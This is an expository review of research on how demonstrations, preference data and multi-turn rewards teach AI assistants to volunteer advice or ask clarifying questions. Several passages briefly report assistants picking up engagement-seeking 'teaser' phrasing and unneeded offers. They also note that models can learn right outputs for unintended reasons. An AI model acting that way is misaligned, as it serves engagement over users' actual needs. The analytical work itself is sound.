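Under the 2025 edition, an assistant that lacks some detail should weigh the consequences of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of asking. Usually it should attempt the task and mention what would help it do better. In one example, a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester without saying which Rochester. OpenAI disapproves of a reply that only asks whether the user means New York or Minnesota. The approved reply lists colleges in Rochester, New York. It ends with the offer "Let me know if you'd like more information about any of these colleges" and an invitation to say if the user meant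 a different Rochester.

In that ending, the invitation to correct the city is useful because the question was ambiguous. The offer of more information is nearly generic, since it would fit any list if "colleges" became "restaurants" or "paints". A labeller who followed the example closely could end every list with such an offer, and a model trained on those lists would only need to change the noun to produce one.

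Other examples call for different judgements. When a user wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband, OpenAI approves of asking what she has in mind and counts a generic card as a violation. When a developer asks for a translation of some Python code and wants only valid JavaScript back, the approved answer opens with a code comment that the program is for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. The developer didn't ask for this context, and it comes before the code it describes. A model could write the comment because it already represents the Node.js functions it is about to use. It could also pick Node.js out of habit and then write code to match the comment.

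The guidance on warnings is closer to the railway clerk's reasoning. If the conversation seems to be heading against the user's long-term goals, the assistant should "briefly and respectfully note this discrepancy" and then accept the user's decision. Allen's clerk worked out the traveller's goal from the question, whereas OpenAI has the assistant assume by default that the user's long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. The rule of thumb for uncertainty is to mention it whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. Applying that rule properly requires thinking about the user's next action, but a demonstration written under it contains only the resulting caveat, and a model can learn which questions usually get one.

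The rule for unrequested actions is stricter than the rule for unrequested words. The assistant should ask for confirmation before doing anything the request doesn't clearly imply.

None of this shows what the training data contain. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, usually set somewhere between the present and three months ahead, and written mainly for people to read. OpenAI acknowledges that training can teach behaviour the Spec rules out. For example, the company has committed to optimising answers for the user's benefit rather than for time on the site that doesn't benefit them, yet in March 2026 it had to update a model to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…". OpenAI also warns that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. For example,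 an assistant could learn to attach warnings to certain topics without inferring anything about the user.

### Two thousand answers with something extra

*Redefining Proactivity for Information Seeking Dialogue* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 2,000 short dialogues written to be proactive. They are based on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset in which each question comes with a short answer and a longer passage. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk turned each short answer into a conversational sentence and used the passage to add to it. They wrote two versions for each question, one that gave additional information and one that offered it.

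One question is who played Mantis in *Guardians of the Galaxy 2*. In the first version, the answer is Pom Klementieff, followed by a note that the user may be interested to know she studied acting at Cours Florent in Paris. In the second, her name is followed by a question about whether the user would like to know where she trained.

Lee and colleagues define a proactive response as one that answers the question and also gives or offers new, related information, to engage the user and keep the conversation going. This standard is much looser than serving a need that the conversation implies. The passenger to Montreal may miss the train without the gate number, but a person who asks about Mantis doesn't need to hear about a drama school. A model could therefore learn these demonstrations perfectly and still be poor at working out what users need.

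The acceptance rules also favour particular wording. An offer must be specific, so "Would you like to know more about her?" fails. Added information must be relevant, go beyond the answer, and sound natural in conversation. Lee and colleagues reject the bare statement that Klementieff trained at Cours Florent in Paris as unnatural, but accept the same fact when it follows "You might be interested to know that". A model that learned to use this phrase before any related fact would satisfy much of the definition. The definition does not require accuracy, although the workers had the passage in front of them.

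The workers wrote the answer and the extra element separately, and the researchers then joined them. On average a task took 55.6 seconds and paid 20 cents. The workers had to pick one fact that was in the passage but missing from the answer, so they were considering a source rather than a user's goal. Since the answer did not have to prepare for the extra element, a model can reproduce these dialogues without backward planning.

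Lee and colleagues also generated such answers by prompting a model in three separate steps. The model first answers the question, then finds a related piece of information, and finally phrases that information as a remark or an offer. A program joins the first output to the third. The second output serves as a short written plan for the third, but it cannot affect the opening sentence, which the model has already written.

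They tried this and other methods on Falcon-40b-instruct, an open model that was already old when the paper appeared. A classifier scored whether each response contained a valid extra element of the requested kind:

| Source of the responses | Added information | Specific offer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no examples | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Plain prompt, three examples | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Three separate steps, no examples | 0.86 | 0.88 |
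| Three steps in a single prompt, no examples | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Three steps in a single prompt, three examples | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Model fine-tuned on 1,000 of the dialogues | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Human writers | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Putting three examples in the prompt more than doubled the single-prompt method's score for added information, bringing it close to the human writers' score. The model evidently needed only a few examples to copy the form. The scores for offers are less reliable because the classifier's labels for offers correlated with human labels at only 0.19, compared with 0.49 for added information.

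Another measure suggests that copying the form was easier than choosing something worth adding. A language model wrote the user's next message, and a second program scored how positive that message was. This uses user-turn generation to score answers, so it does not test what the answering model had foreseen. For added information, the human writers' responses scored 0.67 and the fine-tuned model's 0.55, although the classifier had rated them almost equally. The model given three examples in its prompt scored 0.63. Scores from the simulated replies agreed only loosely with human labels (a correlation of 0.33), and conversational phrasing partly raised them, so the gap may not reflect a difference in judgement about what the user would want.

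Lee and colleagues ran 50 simulated conversations. About 94% ended after one turn when the assistant only answered the question, compared with 34% when it added information and 22% when it made an offer. Conversations averaged 3.2 turns with added information and 3.9 with offers. Lee and colleagues count the longer conversations as a success, but offers lengthen a conversation partly because the user has to ask for the withheld fact, so the extra turns are little evidence that offers serve people better. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that in real use not every turn would warrant a proactive response, but none of their 2,000 dialogues shows when the assistant should only answer the question.

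### What raters reward

Preference data could supply a signal that these demonstrations lack, since raters can mark down unnecessary additions. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined seven public preference datasets without deciding beforehand which features of the answers to look for.

The researchers take two answers to the same prompt, use an existing model to convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds this difference from 32 possible features, using about four per pair on average. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 more pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if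 the resulting labels match the feature's values better than expected by chance.

After that they estimate how each feature relates to the raters' choices:

$$P(y=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta).$$

Here $y=1$ means the rater chose the first answer, $z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ that answer has than the other, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures the preference for the feature and $\gamma$ the preference for length, while $\alpha$ allows for a general tendency to choose the first answer. Movva and colleagues include the length term because earlier work had found that raters in many datasets favour longer answers. Without it, features that amount to length appear as preferences.

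Several of the features they found bear on volunteering. The changes below are in how often an answer wins, with length held constant:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness) | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 points | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
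| LMArena (votes by visitors to a model-comparison site) | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points | 45% |
| Community Alignment (conversations about values) | Stresses practical steps over advice on mindset | +17 points | 15% |
| Community Alignment | Presents things optimistically and omits criticism | +12 points | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1 point, not significant | 12% |
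| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% |
| Reddit (votes on replies) | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points | 12% |

The HH-RLHF raters would probably have approved of OpenAI's Rochester answer, which makes a guess and proceeds, but might have liked the questions about the Valentine's card less. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these judgements may learn to avoid expressing uncertainty, when the raters only wanted an answer where one was possible. Such a model could drop the useful qualification "in a dry room" along with the useless "it depends".

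A warning could also gain or lose reward depending on who judged it. Movva and colleagues had a language model label 10,000 random pairs of answers from each dataset for the same set of features. Reddit users preferred answers that took a critical stance and emphasised bad consequences, while Community Alignment raters disliked them. A warning about paint fumes need not sound critical, but it does mention a bad consequence. A model trained on a mixture of both datasets may learn conflicting lessons about warnings, or none.

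The sustainability result is probably the most informative about volunteered context. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers expressing "diverse values" to each prompt, so some answers brought up the environment whether or not it mattered to the question. Raters strongly disfavored these answers. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. After looking at examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that the topic was mostly irrelevant to the prompts.

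The raters seem to have rightly marked down remarks about sustainability that served no need. But a reward model trained on their labels could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even when a user is choosing insulation and would want to hear about it.

All these effects are correlations, so Movva and colleagues cannot be sure that a feature caused anyone's choice, though they point out that a model can learn a feature that merely accompanies the real cause. They also checked the features against 5,000 pairs for which Community Alignment raters had written their reasons. At least one active feature matched the stated reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for the same number of randomly chosen inactive features.

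### Telling useful additions from length

LMArena voters favored answers with headings and lists even when length was held constant, so they were not just choosing the longer answer. Controlling for length still can't always distinguish a useful addition, such as advice, from padding, because both add words.

Suppose raters prefer "About four hours" plus ten words of advice about the window to the plain answer 75% of the time, or 3 to 1. They also prefer the plain answer plus ten words of padding to the plain answer 60% of the time, or 1.5 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, advice should then beat padding of the same length by $3/1.5 = 2$ to 1, or about 67% of the time, so the preference for advice comes partly from its length and partly from its content. If the dataset contained only the first comparison, no regression could determine how much of the 3 to 1 preference came from length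 and how much from content.

Movva and colleagues use the term *measurable preferences* for this. Raters can express a preference only about something that differs between the answers in front of them. If both answers mention the window, or neither does, the label contains no information about the window. The method for generating answers therefore limits which preferences raters can express. In PRISM, another of the datasets, researchers sampled answers from 21 models, and the pairs differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. The Community Alignment answers differ more in content because the researchers asked for that.

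OpenAI's Rochester example has the same difficulty if treated as a preference pair. Unlike the rejected reply, the approved one answers the question, states which city it assumes and ends with an offer. It is also longer. A reward model fitted to many such pairs could reward any of these differences. To isolate the effect of the offer, a developer would need two replies that are identical except for the offer.

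Movva and colleagues' features are also limited for this purpose because they describe differences between the answers without using the prompt. Adding the prompt to the embeddings did not improve their predictions, perhaps because answers tend to repeat the details that matter ("For a trip to Rome under $1000"). But the same pair of answers, one with the advice about the window and one without, could follow a message from a user who has just said the window is open. Features computed from the answers alone would be the same in that case, even though the advice would be useless.

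The features also leave out much of what raters respond to. They predicted raters' choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a reward model with access to the full text scored 0.766. Some of the difference may reflect whether an addition suited the user, but it could just as well reflect something unrelated.

Pooled judgements also hide disagreement between raters. Community Alignment raters as a group strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. If people differ as much over unrequested advice, an assistant trained on the average preference could offer the right amount for most users but annoy a sizeable minority.

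### Tracing an answer to its examples

An audit of a whole dataset shows how common a pattern is. Researchers can also start from a particular output, such as the sentence about the window, and look for the training examples that made it more likely. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and compare, but repeating this for each of a million examples is impractical. *Influence functions*, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

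The researcher first chooses a quantity to explain, for instance $f(\theta)$, the log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the sentence. The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how much this would change if each weight increased slightly. For a training example $z$, the researcher also computes the gradient of its loss, $\nabla L(z,\theta)$. Training on $z$ pushes the weights in the opposite direction to this gradient. How far they actually move depends on how firmly the other examples hold them in place, which the researcher measures with $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Putting these together gives

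$$I(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

If there are $n$ examples, removing $z$ changes $f$ by about $-I(z)/n$. A positive influence means that the example made the sentence more likely.

The arithmetic is easy to follow in a model with a single weight, which controls only whether the model mentions the window. In the earlier case, 30 of 100 demonstrations mention it, so the fitted model does so with probability $p=0.3$. The gradient of $\log p$ is $1-p=0.7$, and $H$ is $p(1-p)=0.21$. A demonstration that mentions the window has a loss gradient of $-0.7$, so its influence is $0.7\times0.7/0.21\approx2.33$. Removing it should lower $\log p$ by 0.0233, which lowers the probability from 30% to about 29.3%. Retraining on the remaining 99 examples would give $29/99$, also 29.3%. A demonstration that doesn't mention the window has an influence of $-1$, and removing it raises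 the probability to about 30.3%.

A chat model has billions of weights, so $H$ is far too large to compute and researchers have to approximate it. Training also rarely stops at the exact minimum that the formula assumes. Reinforcement learning makes tracing harder still, because the model learns from answers it wrote itself. To trace its advice back to human judgements, a researcher would have to go from the assistant to the reward model that scored those answers, and then to the pairs that trained the reward model.

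A cruder way to connect behaviour to data is to alter a group of examples and retrain. Movva and colleagues did this with LMArena, where raters tended to vote against answers that refused harmful requests. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the pairs that showed this tendency most strongly, then trained a small reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of a standard test, RewardBench 2, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change measurably. A fairly small group of labels had caused much of the reward model's low accuracy on safety.

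The experiment concerned refusals, but the same procedure would work for volunteered advice. A researcher could find pairs in which one answer adds a warning that suits the user, swap the labels, retrain the reward model and see whether the reward for the advice about the window falls. If it falls by the same amount when the prompt mentions a bedroom instead of a bathroom, the original labels had trained the reward model to score warnings higher in general.

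Even a perfect trace of the model's advice to its training examples would not settle how the model produces that advice. In the one-weight example, all 30 demonstrations that mention the window have exactly the same influence, whether their writers thought hard about damp or copied a stock line. Those 30 would also partly explain the advice of a larger model that learned to infer dampness from the word "bathroom". The pattern of influence might help distinguish inference from association. If the most influential examples were all about painting bathrooms, association would be the simpler explanation, whereas strong influence from examples about drying plaster in cellars would suggest that the model had learned something more general about damp. But exactly the same examples could have produced either a model that infers the need and then adds the advice or one that represents the advice before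 it writes "in a dry room".

Audits are better at ruling out the simplest kind of copying. If no demonstration or preference pair mentions both paint and parrots, an assistant that warns a parrot owner about paint fumes did not learn that pairing from either source. It could still have learned it in pretraining, which these audits do not cover.

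## Experiments that change the training

An audit may suggest that certain examples taught an assistant to volunteer advice, but to check this, researchers have to change the training and see whether the behaviour changes too. The experiments so far differ mainly in how much of the conversation after the answer affects the training signal. Demonstrations cover only the answer itself, accept-or-reject judgements also include the user's reaction to an offer, and some newer rewards depend on what happens several turns later. If these longer-range rewards make an assistant show more foresight, it may have learned to plan, or the gain may come from amortised planning, in which later turns are considered only during training.

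### What a thousand demonstrations can do

*LIMA* (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning or preference data. The prompts were diverse, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. Most of the examples came from question-and-answer forums or were written for the purpose.

The paper proposes the *Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, under which a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training.

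A simple calculation shows why so few demonstrations might be enough. Suppose a pretrained model has learned that one in ten people who answer questions online are considerate and add relevant warnings, and that a considerate writer is three times as likely as anyone else to produce each demonstration. By Bayes' rule, five demonstrations multiply the odds that the writer is considerate by $3^5 = 243$, from 1:9 to 27:1, or a probability of about 96%. Fine-tuning doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but very little evidence can be enough to select among behaviours that a model already has. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, compares the effect to students who don't realise they know the answer until they see a few good examples.

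Changing the weights may not be necessary. A sample literature review in *OpenScholar* (2024) includes URIAL, an alignment method that uses no fine-tuning, and its developers also report strong support for the hypothesis. Three examples in the prompt were likewise enough for Lee and colleagues' Falcon model to start adding facts reliably.

The small number of examples doesn't show that proactive advice is only a matter of style. If the tuned model tells the bathroom painter to open the window and no demonstration mentions paint, it may be imitating advice from the pretraining text, or it may have learned in pretraining to infer what people need, and the demonstrations made it do so more often. An effect from so few examples suggests that the model acquired the ability in pretraining, but it doesn't rule out any of the four explanations of a proactive sentence.

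The hypothesis predicts that a small dataset will suffice, but this result would not confirm it, because a large model might learn something new from 1,000 answers. A more demanding test is whether demonstrations bring out a skill that depends on what the user has left unsaid. Recent experiments with proactive questions give mixed results.

### Accepting or rejecting an offer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Agent*, trained models on judgements of single offers. Their agent watches what happens on a user's computer and either proposes a task or stays silent. If an email from John suggests a meeting, for example, the agent can offer to schedule it. This differs from adding advice to an answer, because the user hasn't asked anything. The aim is to maximise the average of

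$$R_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent makes an offer and the user accepts it,}\\ 1 & \text{if the agent stays silent and the user needs nothing,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second line is important because it gives the agent credit for silence, which none of Lee and colleagues' 2,000 dialogues could do.

Lu and colleagues trained a reward model to imitate users' judgements of proposed tasks. Nine language models proposed the tasks, and three people judged each selected proposal. The researchers trained the reward model on 1,640 of the resulting entries and tested it on 120, where it reached an F1 score of 91.80%. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the model's acceptances that people shared, and recall $R$ is the share of people's acceptances that the model reproduced. GPT-4o scored 67.04% as a judge. It approved everything that people approved, but also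 every unneeded offer in the test.

The researchers then generated 6,790 training events in a simulated environment and fine-tuned two open models on them. On 233 events from real computer use, LLaMA-3.1-8B's F1 score rose from 55.06% to 66.25%, and Qwen2-7B's rose from 60.74% to 66.47%. Both fine-tuned models scored slightly above GPT-4o, which reached 64.60%.

These scores look better than they are. An agent that made an offer at every opportunity and got half of them accepted would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 score would be 66.7%. The tuned Qwen2 model had a precision of 49.78% and a recall of 100%. Training made its offers more acceptable, raising its precision from 44%, but it still rarely held back when help wasn't wanted. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the tuned models tend to help as much as possible. The reward model also decided which offers counted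 as accepted in this test, so the scores' accuracy depends on how well it imitates people's judgments.

An extra check on each offer led models to make fewer offers but did not make them much better at judging when to offer help. When GPT-4o received the reward model's feedback on a draft offer, its false alarms fell from 51.85% to 44.74%, but its recall fell from 98.11% to 56.76%.

In one of the better cases, a user opened a payment system's documentation and searched for an authentication tutorial. The tuned LLaMA model offered to summarise the search results and recommend tutorials, while GPT-4o offered nothing. The offer was sensible, but a learned association between searching for a tutorial and wanting a summary would be enough to produce it. The label rewards offers that a person would accept at that moment, whether or not they would help.

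People also differ in which offers they welcome. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated a week of daily life for each of 1,000 characters and trained an assistant on their preferences, including when it may interrupt and how much it may do unasked. The assistant adapted to individual users through *activation steering*, which shifts a model's hidden states while it runs, without changing its weights. Xuan and colleagues report that this worked about as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that 34 human participants preferred the personalised assistant more often. If such a shift can change how readily an assistant steps in, part of its proactivity is probably a general disposition, as the character view suggests.

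### Waiting for the user's reply

Some replies can't be judged properly until the user has responded. Suppose ten people ask an assistant about a football championship, six meaning soccer and four meaning American football. An assistant that assumes soccer can satisfy at most six of them. One that first asks which sport they mean might answer nine correctly. But a rater who reads only the first reply from each assistant would be comparing an answer with a question, and could reasonably prefer the answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why assistants so often assume one meaning.

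Their remedy is to postpone the judgement by one exchange. A simulated user answers the clarifying question, the assistant gives its final answer, and only then does the question receive a score. For $k$ users who asked the same thing but expect different answers, the score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{EM}(\hat y_i, y_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the answer that user $i$ expects, $\hat y_i$ is the answer the assistant finally gives that user, and EM is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if not. When a direct answer does as well as a question, the direct answer wins, so the assistant gets no credit for asking needlessly.

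The experiment comes close to changing only the labels. Zhang and colleagues first taught three models to ask clarifying questions through demonstrations. From each model they sampled candidate questions, paired them, and trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation. In one version, an existing reward model chose the better question from the first turn alone. In another, the choice depended on the final answers. The table gives the F1 scores on 1,960 test questions, where F1 now measures how well the set of final answers matches the set that users expected:

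| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Plus preferences from the first turn | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Plus preferences from the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Preferences from the final answers helped all three models, while preferences from the first turn helped two and slightly hurt the third. The two sets of labels differ in source as well as in lookahead. The first-turn labels came from a general-purpose reward model, whereas the others used the correct answers to questions of the same kind as those in the test. Looking ahead also did not always produce better labels. When Zhang and colleagues ranked questions by how probable the correct answers became after the user's reply, Llama 2 scored 27.2, a little below its result with first-turn preferences.

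They also trained models to choose between asking and answering. The Llama 2 version answered directly 44% of the time. Its choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate. It did better at answering directly when the question was clear and its own answer was correct (61.9% against 55.4%). The model may have learned which questions it could handle, which doesn't require predicting how the conversation will go.

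The labelling method would also work for volunteered advice, although a clarifying question is not itself proactive helpfulness. Someone could compare the answer "About four hours" with and without the remark about the shower by simulating what users do next in each case.

### Scoring a simulated conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the method to several turns. They start from a conversation and a candidate answer. Another model plays the user, with a goal in mind that the assistant can't see, such as a particular finished article. The two continue for a limited number of turns, and the procedure repeats this to sample several possible continuations. A score for each whole conversation then counts towards the candidate answer:

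$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j \mid h_j, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid h_j, m_j)}\left[R^*(h_j, m_j, f \mid g)\right].$$

Here $m_j$ is the assistant's answer at turn $j$, $h_j$ is the conversation before it, $f$ is a possible continuation, and $g$ is the user's goal. MR stands for "multiturn-aware reward". If three continuations score 0.9, 0.5 and 1.0, the answer's reward is their average, 0.8.

The score for a conversation $t$ is roughly

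$$R^*(t \mid g) \simeq S(\mathrm{Extract}(t), y_g) - \min[\lambda \cdot \mathrm{TokenCount}(t), 1] + R_{\mathrm{LLM}}(t).$$

The first term compares the final product with a reference solution $y_g$, for example by running code against tests. The second penalises length, with $\lambda$ setting the severity, so that the assistant gains nothing by prolonging the conversation. The third is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

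Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with these rewards in four ways. They fine-tuned it on conversations built from the highest-scoring answers, or used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of answers generated in advance. They then trained each of the resulting models further on its own fresh answers, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for the first and "online" DPO for the second. The two baselines were the original model and the same model with a prompt that encouraged follow-up and clarifying questions. All of them worked with simulated users on documents, programs and mathematics problems:

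| Model | Document similarity to the goal (BLEU) | Programs that passed | Correct mathematics answers | Engagement in document work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Original with a proactive prompt | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| Fine-tuned on high-scoring conversations | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 68 |
| The same, then PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 78 |
| DPO on stored pairs | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 82 |
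| The same, then online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the best baselines. In mathematics, this means 4 more correct answers per hundred. Engagement improved by an average of 46.3%, but a similar rating was part of the training reward, so a large increase is less surprising.

The best evidence that the later turns mattered comes from the document task. Wu and colleagues also trained a model there with the same scoring terms applied immediately, without simulating any later turns. That model did worse than models whose rewards included one, two or three later turns.

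In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model's function also converts everything to lower case and discards common words, which the user did not want. The trained model asks about such choices first. A judge of immediate helpfulness rates the first reply higher because it looks more complete, but the question scores much higher under the reward that includes later turns. Like the question, the original model's additions were unrequested, so in this case training on consequences removed some unhelpful proactive behaviour.

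Training also made the model more likely to ask questions in general. Wu and colleagues tested the programming-trained model on questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but it also asked needlessly on about 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. A purely fixed habit would have raised both rates by similar amounts, and perfect inference about what the user meant would have raised only the first, so the result falls between the two.

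In the study with people, 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". Another complained of having to repeat information, which would be surprising if the assistant kept track of what the user still had to supply.

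The lay summary of *CollabLLM* describes the method as one that teaches a model "to look several turns into the future". The training procedure certainly does that, but the finished assistant doesn't simulate any users when it answers. Leaving aside any penalty for drift, the best answer to a conversation $h$ under this reward is

$$m^*(h) = \arg\max_m\, \mathbb{E}_{g \mid h}\left[\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g)\right],$$

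which averages over the goals that a user with that conversation might have. The right-hand side involves many possible futures. Once they have been averaged, however, the best answer depends only on $h$, and a table that listed it for every conversation would earn the maximum reward without representing any future at all.

No network could store such a table, so it has to generalise, and learning to infer what users want would be an efficient way to do so. The reward strongly encourages this inference. It encourages the model much less to represent its own later words, unless the answer is long enough that its parts need to fit together. Better prediction of the user's next message would be a further effect, which can be tested separately by having the model generate user turns.

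Changing the consequences of a behavior after training could reveal how much a model relies on stored habits. Suppose a model has learned to ask about vague requests, and a user then writes, "My phone is about to die, so I'll read your answer but can't reply." A model relying on habit would still ask a useless question, while one that predicted the effect of asking would state an assumption and answer. But a model could also answer directly because it had learned that people with dying phones want short answers, so a researcher would need to test several unusual reasons why the user can't reply.

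The results are also relevant to Hanna and Ameisen's hypothesis that training on a model's own fresh answers creates more pressure to plan. Online DPO scored higher than DPO on stored pairs in all four columns, but it started from a model already trained on the stored pairs, so it had more training. Even a fair comparison could only show that online DPO produces better answers, which could come from a wider range of useful habits rather than planning.

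### Rewarding questions that uncover hidden information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, built a task in which the assistant has to find missing information. They took professional writing assignments from 25 fields and hid two parts of each, the recommended procedure and the required form of the result. The assistant saw the objective and the facts, and could ask a simulated user up to five questions. GPT-4o then wrote the document from the information those questions brought out.

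A question earned a reward of 1 if the simulated user needed at least one hidden sentence to answer it, and 0 otherwise. The reward depended only on the next reply, not on the quality of the finished document. Huang and colleagues chose it because long documents are hard to score and useful questions are rare early in training.

Documents produced with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way with PPO satisfied 65% of the hidden requirements, as judged by a language model. The figure was 50% for the untrained Qwen model and 51% for GPT-4o. In 30 comparisons with OpenAI's o3-mini, human annotators preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20% of the time, and the rest were ties.

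The same experiment found that training on demonstrations made the models perform worse. After fine-tuning on synthetic conversations full of clarifying questions, Qwen fell to 46% and GPT-4o to 47%. This is some evidence against the idea that demonstrations merely select a skill the model already has, but the way Huang and colleagues made the conversations may explain the drop. They gave a language model the whole assignment, including the hidden parts, and had it write a dialogue that would uncover those parts. The model writing the questions therefore already had the answers. A student model that saw only the objective and the facts could learn how such questions sound, but it often lacked the information that explained why a particular question was the right one.

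Demonstrations of the window advice could fail in the same way if their writers knew something about the user that wasn't in the prompt. The model would then learn to give the advice at the right rate but to the wrong people.

A general habit of asking about structure could also explain the reward's success. The hidden text always contained a procedure and a specification, so an assistant could earn the reward repeatedly by asking how to structure the work, whatever the work was. When the assignment was a plan for teaching mathematics to seven-year-olds, the trained model asked how to create "a flexible lesson-plan framework" and how to build on existing knowledge. The annotators liked such questions, which did uncover hidden requirements but would suit a lesson plan in almost any subject. To test whether the model had learned more than this habit, Huang and colleagues would have to hide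 different kinds of information in different assignments and see whether the questions changed accordingly.

### Comparing searches that share a past

Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, assign credit for consequences more precisely. They studied an agent that uses tools, a different setting from ordinary chat. The agent's questions are search queries to a document collection, so it can pursue a need without asking the user.

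They distinguish *horizontal* from *vertical* proactivity. For example, a customer wants to exchange the boots in an order for size 8, and gives a name and postcode but no order number. The agent can already tell that it needs the customer's account, so looking it up unasked is horizontal proactivity. Vertical proactivity is following up needs that only newly found evidence reveals. Here, the account shows which order contains the boots, and the order shows which boots to look for in size 8.

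To measure both, they use a *need graph*. Each node is a piece of evidence that the task requires, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the agent must find the first piece before it can specify the second. They derive these graphs, which the agent never sees, from the way existing benchmarks break down their questions. For example, one question in MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, asks when "Meet Me in the birthplace of Gracie's director" takes place. An agent has to find the director of *Gracie* (Davis Guggenheim), then his birthplace (St. Louis), and then when the film set there takes place. If $V$ is the set of required pieces and $S$ is the set the agent found, its *coverage* is $|V \cap S|/|V|$, so finding two of these three pieces gives 67%.

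The agent has two parts. A *questioner*, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, asks one question at a time or stops. A *drafter*, which stays fixed during training, rewrites a draft answer from the evidence found so far. Any change in the evidence or the draft therefore results from a question.

For training, Levy and colleagues took a recorded search, sampled eight alternative questions at one step, and continued each branch to its end. The branches shared everything before that step, so only the question deliberately differed. A branch ranked higher if it answered the task, but this criterion decided only 6% of the training pairs. Otherwise, the ranking depended first on how soon the branch found all the required evidence, then on how much evidence each turn added.

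The questioner first learned to imitate the best sampled question or a well-timed stop. It then learned by direct preference optimisation, initially from pairs of questions and later from such pairs plus examples that ranked asking above stopping while evidence was still missing.

On 200 unseen MuSiQue tasks, the trained questioner covered 89.5% of the required evidence, compared with 78.3% for the same model with only a prompt. Levy and colleagues gave both models the same number of questions on each task, so the trained model could not gain an advantage by asking more. On two other benchmarks, coverage rose from 78.4% to 85.5% and from 88.2% to 93.1%. The trained model also beat a prompted model fifteen times its size on two of the three benchmarks, but Claude Opus 5 with a plain prompt scored 2.9 points higher than the trained model on MuSiQue.

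Results on a separate set of MuSiQue tasks, which the researchers used during development, show what each kind of training contributed:

| Training | Extra coverage over the prompted model | Stops once the evidence is complete | Keeps asking while evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | none | 15% | 96% |
| Imitation | 4.9 points | 95% | 87% |
| Imitation, then pairs of questions | 16.7 points | 99% | 86% |
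| Imitation, then only asking over stopping | −0.5 points | 10% | almost 100% |
| Full training (two runs) | 15.7 and 15.4 points | 43% | 94% |

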